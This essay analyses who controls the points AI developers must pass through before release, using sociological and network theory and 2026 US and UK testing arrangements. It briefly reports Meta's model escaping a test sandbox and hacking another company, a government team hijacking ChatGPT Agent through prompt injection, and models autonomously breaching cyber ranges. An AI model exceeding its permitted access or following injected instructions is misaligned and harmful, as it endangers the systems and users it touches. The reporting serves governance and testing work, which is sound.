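# Obligatory passage points in AI governance and who controls them

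## What an obligatory passage point is

An obligatory passage point is a position that other actors must go through to reach their own goals. The term comes from the sociology of science. Michel Callon used it in the 1980s to explain how three marine biologists made themselves indispensable to the fishermen of a French bay. In AI governance, the concept can be used to examine whom a company must go through to release a powerful model, and who set that requirement.

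In the United States, the answer was unclear in 2026. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. An executive order that month told federal agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers could use it to give the government up to 30 days with a model with advanced cyber capabilities before releasing it to selected partners, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Section 3(c) of the order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) singles out as critical, bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order therefore gave officials no power to hold a model back,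 but they were still asking for a say over who could use one. Outsiders could not check the framework's terms because the White House finalised it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

It is not obvious whether a position like that is obligatory, or what would make it so. Callon's case is a good starting point because the biologists had no legal power.

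### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) begins with a conference at Brest in 1972. Scallops had become a Christmas luxury in France, and year-round dredging, starfish and a series of hard winters had almost wiped out the stock at Brest. St Brieuc Bay had fared better because it had fewer predators and its scallops carry coral (the roe that buyers like) for only half the year, so boats dredged only during those months. But catches there were falling too. Three biologists from CNEXO, a public body for marine research, had returned from Japan with a possible remedy. Japanese growers hung netted collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae attached themselves and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then sowed the young shellfish on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later.

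Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany. The local species, *Pecten maximus*, is different from the Japanese one, and scientists had hardly studied it. The fishermen had seen only the adults they dredged up. So the biologists' research question became whether the larvae of *Pecten maximus* anchor.

Callon is interested in how much the biologists made depend on that question. In their reports and articles, they also described everyone else involved and said what each wanted. According to them, the fishermen chased quick profits and would ruin themselves if they went on, but understood their long-term interest and would therefore want the bay restocked. Scientific colleagues knew nothing about these scallops and would want to learn. The scallops would survive and multiply if they had shelter. Callon counts the animals as an actor alongside the people, though he warns in a footnote against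 crediting them with motives. His point is that the plan relied on the larvae behaving in a certain way, just as it relied on the fishermen doing so.

With the parties defined this way, the three biologists could argue that no party would get what it wanted alone, and that all of them first needed to find out how the larvae anchor. The biologists were running that investigation, so anyone who accepted their description of the problem had to go through them.

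Callon calls the whole process translation and divides it into four overlapping stages. In problematisation, the researchers define the problem so that they become indispensable. In interessement, they lock the others into the proposed roles. In enrolment, the parties negotiate and accept those roles. In mobilisation, the researchers make sure that a few spokesmen really represent the larger groups they speak for.

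The work was slow. The biologists sank lines of collectors in the bay and lost some results to currents and to visitors who tangled the gear. They learned that the scallops developed more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, and that larvae attached more often within five metres of the sea floor. On land, they showed the fishermen's delegates curves of the shrinking stock and told them about Japan. The delegates agreed without discussion. Fellow scientists were willing to believe that the larvae anchored, based on about a hundred of them, if the biologists credited earlier work. By November 1974, three people in an amphitheatre in Brest could speak for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists.

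When the biologists repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. The biologists blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, but perhaps the first anchorages had been an accident. The young scallops from the one good year lay behind a concrete belt in part of the bay. One Christmas Eve the fishermen took them, despite what their delegates had promised. The biologists' colleagues, the laboratory's director and the bodies that had agreed to pay for the experiment grew sceptical. At this stage Callon asks whether anchorage is an obligatory passage point.

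The biologists built their position out of reports, nets and meetings, and it held as long as other people and the larvae behaved as the reports had described. The American testing framework was built too. It dates from an executive order, which a president can revoke.

Their position also depended on one way of defining the problem. If everyone had blamed the decline on too many boats, the fishermen would have had to deal with whoever set the quotas, and how larvae anchor would have remained a matter for specialists. The executive order on AI likewise defines the danger as cyber capability, so the measure is a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, determines which models cross the threshold, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* explains. A different definition would give that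 role to different people. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, complained in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Companies take part in this defining too. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that developers assess their models' alignment (whether a model acts as people intend), monitoring and security before they start training. Under his plan, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could then block a release, or even internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. The proposal is serious and stricter than anything in the June order. With it, Anthropic is also proposing where to place a gate that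 it and other developers would have to pass through.

A passage point can lapse, as the biologists' did in the bay, partly because the empty collectors undermined their evidence. They had treated a hundred larvae as representative of a whole population, which then behaved differently. Anyone who tests an AI model similarly assumes that its behaviour in the test will match its behaviour in use. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

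The Christmas Eve raid was a bypass, a way to reach a goal without going through the passage point. The biologists may still have been right about the fishermen's long-term interest, since their programme might have been necessary for restocking the bay. But the fishermen did not need it to have scallops to sell that Christmas. A position is obligatory only relative to a goal, and the people who hold it can be wrong about which goal others will act on. An AI company may find a voluntary test unavoidable if it wants a government's goodwill, but may see the same test as a delay it can skip if it wants above all to ship before a rival.

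After losing the position, the biologists changed their collectors and began a large campaign to educate the fishermen. Callon reports that ten years after the conference there was a certified body of knowledge about the scallops and an organised community of specialists to study them. The fishermen were also doing well, earning about £25,000 a year in 1984 for five hours' work a week over six months.

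### Several passage points at once

Callon tells his story from the side of the three biologists, and it might look different from other participants' points of view. Star and Griesemer (1989) raised this objection in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, based on a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. To do his research on evolution and habitat, Grinnell needed amateur collectors, patrons, university administrators and hired field hands, who all had their own purposes.

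Star and Griesemer argue that Callon's model funnels the concerns of many people into one narrow point, where the narrator stands. At the museum they studied, they found several people trying to do this at once, each making their own work the point others had to pass through. None of them could simply dictate to the others, because anyone who wants to keep allies without coercion has to leave the allies' own interests intact. Anyone who establishes a passage point must then defend it against others who would displace it.

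The museum managed this partly through Grinnell's exact rules for collecting and recording specimens, which let people with different aims contribute to one collection. It also relied on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, such as a species or the terrain of California, which each group could use in its own way and all could still recognise. They concede that their own account leans towards the director and the sponsor, whose side of the story is much fuller than the amateur collectors'. This does not weaken the objection much, and if anything it shows how hard it is to avoid telling such a story from the manager's point of view.

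The correction matters for AI because governments and private bodies are building such positions at the same time. In September 2026 the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to undergo an American review before the British government tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The request would have put one government's passage point in front of another's.

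Having several passage points can strengthen or weaken them. If a developer has to satisfy every tester, each one is still obligatory. If it can pick one, some test may be obligatory but no particular tester is, and the developer can choose the most convenient. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a related doubt with the Associated Press, asking what government testing is for once the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

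### Who the actors are

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five of them. With so few, it is feasible to examine every major release, but one company's refusal leaves a large gap in what gets examined.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice. It was called CAISI until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press, although nearly all the leading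 developers are American.

Third-party evaluators belong to neither the developers nor the government. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is one of the best known. In autumn 2026 it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Others include the research lab Transluce and the start-up Irregular. During a cybersecurity test that Irregular ran for Meta, a misconfiguration let Meta's model reach the internet, and the model hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Safety organisations are bodies whose chief purpose is to reduce risks from AI, and the main ones are the safety institutes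 and the nonprofit evaluators.

Auditors are joining them. In December 2026, the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. One signer, Nvidia, also belongs to another group, the compute suppliers, which provide chips, data centres and cloud services (together called compute). These suppliers do not examine models, but developers cannot train or run models without compute.

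Governments run institutes, write laws, buy AI systems and can restrict chip sales. Different parts of the same government sometimes have different goals.

### Holding a passage point and controlling it

In St Brieuc the people who did the work at the passage point had also created it, but they depended on a laboratory director and funders who could have stopped the programme. In AI governance the gap between doing the work and having control is much wider, so it helps to distinguish the holder of a passage point from its controller. The holder is the organisation that occupies it and does its work, for instance by running the tests. The controller is whoever can open it, close it, move it or give it to someone else.

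Sometimes one organisation comes close to being both. The Associated Press contrasts AI with road safety, where a US agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI is in a weaker position. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Some critics fear that politicians will alter or mute its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. On either view, the White House decides how much the centre's work counts.

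A private evaluator has a different controller. Anthropic invited METR in and controls its position there. Large developers can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press notes. An evaluator working on these terms is not necessarily compliant, since METR's findings were unwelcome to anyone hoping for a slower pace.

A compulsory test does not necessarily control release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require every developer to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. Whoever sets the agency's budget and staffing would therefore largely control the requirement.

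## What makes a position obligatory, and how to test for it

Whether a developer has to go through a testing organisation depends on what the developer wants and whether it could get that elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He drew mostly on research into small groups but meant the theory to cover organisations and nations as well.

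### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson treated power as a property of a relation between two actors, which can be people or groups. Someone may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so "X has power" means little unless we say over whom. For this reason he objected to studies that rank the most powerful people in a town.

He starts from dependence. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A can give or withhold, and less if B can get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. In his example, an employee with other job offers depends less on the current employer if taking one of them would cost little in travel. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson's central claim is that it equals B's dependence on A:

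power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same equation holds in the other direction, so both sides usually have some power. A developer may want an evaluator's report to reassure its customers, while the evaluator wants access to the developer's models. If many evaluators could write the report and only about five companies have a frontier model, the evaluator will usually be more dependent.

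Being important is different from being hard to replace. Emerson asks whether people value a baseball pitcher above a centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he thinks scarcity is decisive. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could do the most valuable safety work in the industry and still have little power if a developer could easily hire another.

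Power can also shift without either side doing anything differently. Emerson imagines two children who are each other's only playmate. A third child moves in and befriends the first but not the second. The first child now needs the second less and, Emerson predicts, will slowly come to dominate their games. If the second and third children then become friends, the balance returns. Similarly, home builders in a town with a single lender would welcome another.

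Emerson thinks unequal relations are unstable because the stronger side tends to use its advantage, and the weaker side then looks for a way out. He lists four options: the weaker side can become less interested in what the stronger side provides, find another source, give the stronger side status so that it comes to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. A developer facing a demanding tester could give up a market that requires the test, look for another tester, offer the tester prestige, or agree with the other developers to refuse. A joint refusal is easier to organise among five companies than among five hundred. The theory does not predict which option people will take, which Emerson says depends on the case.

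Power is hard to measure because it can exist without being used. In Emerson's account, it becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather not do. If a developer submits every model to a tester, that is only weak evidence of the tester's power, since the developer may want the results anyway or the tester may never ask for anything inconvenient. It would be much better evidence if the tester asked for an unwelcome delay and got it.

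Emerson also leaves the exact relation between wanting and alternatives to later research. In two experiments he reports, people conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Those results fit the theory, but conforming to a group is very different from a government negotiating with an AI company.

### Every path to the goal

Alternatives are easier to check when drawn as a network. Each actor is a node, and a line between two nodes, called a tie, means that the two actors can deal with each other. A position is obligatory if every path to the goal runs through it. Suppose that a developer wants to sell a model and its customers will buy only a tested one. If there is only one tester, the only path from the developer to the customers runs through it, so the tester's position is obligatory. Graph theorists call such a node a cut vertex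 because removing it splits the network.

With a second tester, neither one is obligatory. Now suppose that customers also want an accreditor to recognise the test:

```
             Tester 1
            /        \
Developer              Accreditor --- Customers
            \        /
             Tester 2
```

Both paths from the developer to the customers run through the accreditor, so it is obligatory even though it never tests a model. The testers are holders because they do the work. The accreditor is closer to being the controller because it can stop recognising one tester and leave the other as the only path. But if customers become willing to buy an untested model, there is a direct path from the developer to them, and nobody in between is obligatory.

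A node's number of ties, which network theorists call its degree, can be a misleading guide to whether the node is obligatory. An evaluator could have contracts with every developer and several governments and still be easy to avoid. An obscure licensing office with only two ties could be unavoidable because it lies on the only path.

Each goal needs its own diagram, because the same developer may need no test to use a model internally, one test to sell it to the public, and a different one to sell it to an army.

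### The aircraft whose managers lost control

In 1965 the British government cancelled the TSR.2, a supersonic strike and reconnaissance aircraft, after years of work. In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), John Law and Michel Callon use the case to examine how a project becomes, or fails to become, an obligatory passage point.

Law and Callon argue that a project needs two networks. One, which they call the global network, consists of outside parties that supply money, specifications and political support, or at least agree not to interfere. The other, the local network, does the work and includes objects such as engines and drawings as well as designers and factories. The outside parties provide resources because they expect something back, in this case an aircraft. In the meantime, the managers have some time and privacy to try things out and make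 mistakes. To keep this freedom, they have to be the only link between the two networks.

The outside parties wanted different things from the TSR.2. The Royal Air Force wanted a new combat aircraft while official policy relied on nuclear missiles. The Treasury would accept one cheap, versatile aircraft at most. The Ministry of Supply, which handled procurement, wanted to push more than a dozen airframe manufacturers into mergers. The Navy was buying a small aircraft, the Buccaneer, and wanted the air force to buy it too, which would have lowered the price. The air force's planners removed that alternative, in Emerson's terms, by asking for an aircraft so much larger, faster and longer-ranged that the Buccaneer could not replace it.

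On paper, the managers were the only link. The Ministry of Supply believed that one designer should coordinate every part of a weapon system, and it made the manufacturer Vickers the prime contractor. Vickers worked with English Electric, and the two became part of the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC). In practice, a series of committees shared the control that the ministry had promised to one company, and no single agency could direct the whole project.

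The ministry awarded many of the most important contracts itself, and BAC controlled only about 30 percent of the spending. The design team unanimously wanted a Rolls-Royce engine, but the ministry chose Bristol Siddeley, apparently to encourage mergers. Equipment suppliers talked directly to the Air Staff, the air force's planners, who then changed specifications that BAC thought it had settled. Some subcontractors bypassed BAC and went to the ministry to get better terms. Subcontractors also learned that the project had powerful opponents in government. They doubted that the aircraft would ever fly, charged high prices and gave the work low priority.

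The ministry instead thought that BAC was managing the project badly. Both explanations could be true, because a manager everyone can bypass will also look weak.

Estimates of the TSR.2's total cost rose from up to £250 million in January 1959 to an official figure of £400 million in November 1963. In December 1962 an engine exploded during a ground test and destroyed the aircraft carrying it, and engineers did not find the cause until the summer of 1964. Australia chose a rival American aircraft, the F-111. The TSR.2 made a successful first flight eighteen days before the general election of October 1964. Labour, which had criticised the project in opposition, won the election, then cancelled the aircraft in April 1965 and took out an option to buy the F-111.

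It is unclear how much of this happened because BAC was not the only link. The engine had a real mechanical fault, and BAC could not have prevented a change of government. The F-111 probably mattered a great deal too, because it met almost the same specification and was already in production, so the air force had another way of getting what it wanted. Law and Callon include all of these events and treat control of the link as one of three connected factors, alongside keeping the outside parties' support and getting the work done. We can learn how a position fails from one cancelled aircraft, but we would need more cases to estimate how often positions fail for this reason.

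Law later became wary of telling the story of the TSR.2 from one centre. *Aircraft Stories* (Law, 2002) tells several overlapping stories about the aircraft, because Law doubted that such an object has a single, solid core. Star and Griesemer make a similar complaint, that Callon's earlier model follows the manager's view. The same concern applies to asking only evaluators how much evaluators matter.

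An AI evaluator can be in a position like BAC's. It sits between the governments and customers who want to know whether a model is safe, and the developer's engineers and the model itself. If officials can get the same information from the developer, or agree the terms of a release with its executives, they don't need the evaluator. The Trump administration negotiated directly with OpenAI in this way when it asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A testing centre can have an official title and a share of the work while governments and developers make the important decisions without it.

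### Seeing what passes and cutting others off

Someone can use a hard-to-avoid position in more than one way. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways that states use the hubs of global finance and the internet. A state with access to a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. A state can also limit or punish other parties' use of the hub, which it calls the chokepoint effect.

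Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send payment instructions. Until the 1970s, banks relied on public telegram and telex systems, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own system, and its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. A group of European and American banks therefore founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. It sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries. Each new member made the service more useful to the others and harder to leave, and almost all banks came to depend on it.

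SWIFT holds this position but does not fully control it. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and the United States and its European allies can make it hand over information and cut off other countries when they agree to do so. On the internet, the United States can require companies at the hubs to provide information even without its allies' consent, but it lacks the institutions to require them to cut off another state.

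The American testing framework of 2026 has a similar gap, because officials can examine a model but cannot hold back its release. The results could still help officials prepare defences or persuade lawmakers to act. A chip supplier is in almost the opposite position, because it can refuse a customer but learns little about the models the customer trains.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as any actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, so the term is not limited to states. A developer that decides which evaluators can access its models fits this definition, with the evaluators as the weaker side.

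Scholars disagree about how long such positions last. Farrell and Newman think that hubs tend to strengthen themselves, at least in the short to medium term, because anyone who wants to replace one has to persuade many users to move together. They contrast this with the view of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and to become less unequal over time. Farrell and Newman also cite an attempt to bypass a hub. Britain had a near monopoly on international communications before the First World War, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless. By 2025 they were warning, in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, that other powers could now use chokepoints of their own against the United States. Hubs may therefore be as durable as they claimed, even if no single country controls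 them all.

Edward Fishman, also writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, not just the largest market share. The dollar is involved in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. On a network diagram, the remaining alternatives would count as a bypass, so neither position would be obligatory. But an alternative may be too slow or expensive for most people to use, so we also need to know how much time and money each path takes.

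### A simple model of what a tester can demand

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer is deciding whether to submit an AI model to a test. The test costs the developer *c*, mostly through delay. Passing is worth *b*, for example because customers trust the model more. If the developer skips the test, it faces a penalty of *L* with probability *p*, for an expected loss of *pL*.

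Taking the test leaves the developer with *b* − *c*, and skipping it leaves the developer with −*pL*. It accepts the test only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means:

*c* ≤ *b* + *pL*

Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $10 million and passing a test is worth $50 million. If skipping the test carries a 10 percent chance of a $500 million penalty, the expected cost of skipping is $50 million. The developer will therefore accept a test that costs up to $100 million, or 10 days of delay. If the chance rises to 90 percent and the penalty to $2 billion, the expected cost of skipping rises to $1.8 billion and the limit to $1.85 billion, or 185 days.

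Now add a rival tester, whose test costs *c′* and brings a benefit of *b′*. If either test satisfies the law, the developer will choose the first only if:

*c* ≤ *c′* + (*b* − *b′*)

If a rival tester offers the same benefit in five days, the first tester's limit falls to five days, however large the penalty for skipping both tests.

| Chance of penalty | Size of penalty | Rival tester | Longest delay the developer accepts |
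|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | None | 10 days |
| 10% | $2 billion | None | 25 days |
| 90% | $500 million | None | 50 days |
| 90% | $2 billion | None | 185 days |
| 90% | $2 billion | Same benefit in 5 days | 5 days |

The tester chooses how long its test takes, but other people control most of the factors that determine whether it can insist on the test. Legislators set the penalty, and enforcers largely determine the chance that a developer will pay it. Buyers affect the benefit of passing, so even a voluntary test can become hard to refuse. If a government offered contracts worth $500 million only to developers that had passed, the limit in the first row would rise from 10 days to 60 with no change in the penalty.

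Whoever writes the list of approved testers can also move the limit from 5 days to 185 without changing either test. In the last row, the law accepts either test. If it accepted only the first, a developer that used the rival would still face the $1.8 billion expected penalty, so the first tester could again ask for 185 days.

Competition between developers weakens the tester's position. If a race made each day of delay cost $50 million instead of $10 million, the 10-day limit would fall to 2 days and the 185-day limit to 37, leaving much less time for testing even though the rule itself had not changed.

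The model also assumes that the developer expects to pass. If the developer thinks it has an even chance, the expected benefit falls to $25 million and the limit in the first row drops from 10 days to 7.5, even before we count the harm from a published failure. This is a serious problem for voluntary testing, because developers with good reason to worry about their models have the least incentive to submit them.

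These calculations cover a single release, so they leave out reputation built up over time. If a developer skips one test, officials and customers may trust it less at the next release, so skipping would hurt it more than the penalty alone. An evaluator with years of accurate findings is harder to replace than a newcomer with the same equipment, but if an evaluator passes everyone, its approval may soon be worth very little.

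The model also leaves out legitimacy. People sometimes obey a rule because they think it rightful, even when they would gain by breaking it. Emerson explains legitimate authority as power backed by a coalition. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Similarly, a tester may have wide support for examining an AI model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but none for delaying the model to help a competitor. The tester's authority would cover the first demand and not the second, even if both delayed the developer by the same number of days.

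The limit also doesn't show what a tester will actually ask for. A small nonprofit that needs a developer's permission to do its work may ask for much less than the developer would accept. As Emerson pointed out, dependence runs both ways, so a test of whether the tester's position is obligatory must also cover whether the tester can say no to the developer.

Taken together, the theories suggest five questions to ask about any position that someone calls obligatory:

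1. Who must pass through it? A rule may bind a few large developers and leave out smaller or foreign ones.
2. For what goal? A developer may need approval to sell to a government but not to train a model or use it internally.
3. What does going round it cost? The answer includes the likely penalty, the business that the developer would lose and the price of any alternative.
4. Who can move the gate? This could be whoever writes the rule, pays for the testing, grants access or decides which testers count.
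5. What can the holder refuse? A tester that can withhold approval, publish an unwelcome result or walk away has more power than one that can only hand its findings to somebody else.

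## Government testing by agreement before a model is released

The British and American governments both test AI models before release, by agreement with developers. Neither government's testing centre can block a release, so the centres' influence depends on why developers take part and what they do with the findings.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help to test advanced models before and after release. The commitment had no legal force. Britain also launched AISI at the summit. The responsible department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and by May 2024 AISI had a technical team of more than 30.

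A dispute soon arose over whether the companies were honoring the Bletchley commitment. In February 2024, AISI reported that it had begun testing models before release. In April, Politico reported that several of the largest developers had not let the institute test their newest models before launch. Both reports could be accurate, because AISI could begin testing with only one developer's cooperation. The commitment did not specify which models a company should submit, how early or in what form, so it was hard to show that anyone had broken it.

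The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The American and British governments had already agreed to test models together, and by December they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The Trump administration at first scrapped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome. It began to change course after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too good at finding serious software vulnerabilities to release publicly, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of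 them on unreleased models. That is a lot for a small office, but the total doesn't measure how thorough each evaluation was.

### One test from start to finish

For example, both governments tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and OpenAI described some of what they found.

OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US and UK governments. CAISI's 2026 agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments.

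The developer then supplies a version of the model. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system worked. When AISI was testing safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it internal policy documents and model variants with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Testers want these less protected versions because a public model may refuse to help with an attack. They can see from a refusal that the safeguard worked, but they learn little about what the model could do without it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules) for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The more capable model could therefore look less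 dangerous with its safeguards on. Testers also need the protected version, since most customers will use it.

It is less clear how much time testers get. The American executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days for certain models, but CAISI's announcement of its agreements mentions no minimum. Time matters more as models work for longer on their own. In AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's July 2026 warning that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A developer that gives testers little time or computing power could therefore get a reassuring result without hiding anything.

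The tests range from hundreds of written questions, which software can mark, to attacks that take specialists weeks to devise. CAISI's team looked for ways to take over ChatGPT Agent and found two new vulnerabilities. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. Then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an AI agent mistakes an attacker's instructions for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

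CAISI reported the flaws and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet. AISI met weekly with OpenAI and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its engineering and policy enforcement, and retrained models.

The developer decides when to release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* contrasts AISI with regulators, because the institute neither approves nor bans models. AISI does not seem to want that role at present. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent to customers when CAISI, looking for flaws, carried out its main attack on the product.

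### Why developers take part

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Developers must therefore get something from the tests.

One benefit is the governments' expertise. AISI attributes developers' continued cooperation to evaluations that are rigorous, reproducible and based on real-world risks. The institute has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI has also praised both governments' knowledge of machine learning, national security and measurement. By August 2026 the company was asking American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI finds the tests useful, although it might also prefer a helpful tester to a regulator.

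Governments can also offer classified knowledge. A developer can hire hackers and chemists, but it can't hire someone to tell it what an intelligence agency knows about a foreign weapons programme. CAISI brings in evaluators from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. AISI argued in October 2024 that state evaluators are unusually well placed to use national security information in their tests. Access to this information is probably the best reason to think a government tester is irreplaceable, but it matters only for some risks. A developer doesn't need it to test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

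The third benefit is goodwill from the government. The commerce secretary made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews of all new models when CAISI signed its May 2026 agreements. A company might accept a voluntary test partly to show that a compulsory one is unnecessary.

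Despite these benefits, a developer could still bypass AISI. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without submitting it to the institute, although it had given American testers access. AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Anthropic suffered no obvious penalty in Britain.

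The release still involved some government testing. For Anthropic, the American centre may have substituted for the British one. AISI was testing the latest models again in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after a White House request interrupted its access for 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident the arrangement would continue, but acknowledged that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

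### Zero Energy

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model attacks on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small and poorly defended company network, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). AISI could not say whether the model would also succeed against a well-defended network. Its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it planned to build harder ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

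Zero Energy was the hardest of the new ranges. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate account-management systems for its corporate, management and research parts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run security software. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. To gain control of the research systems, it had to recover a scrambled form of their administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models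 crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* notes that AISI gave the models only this objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI kept the internet off throughout.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
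| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

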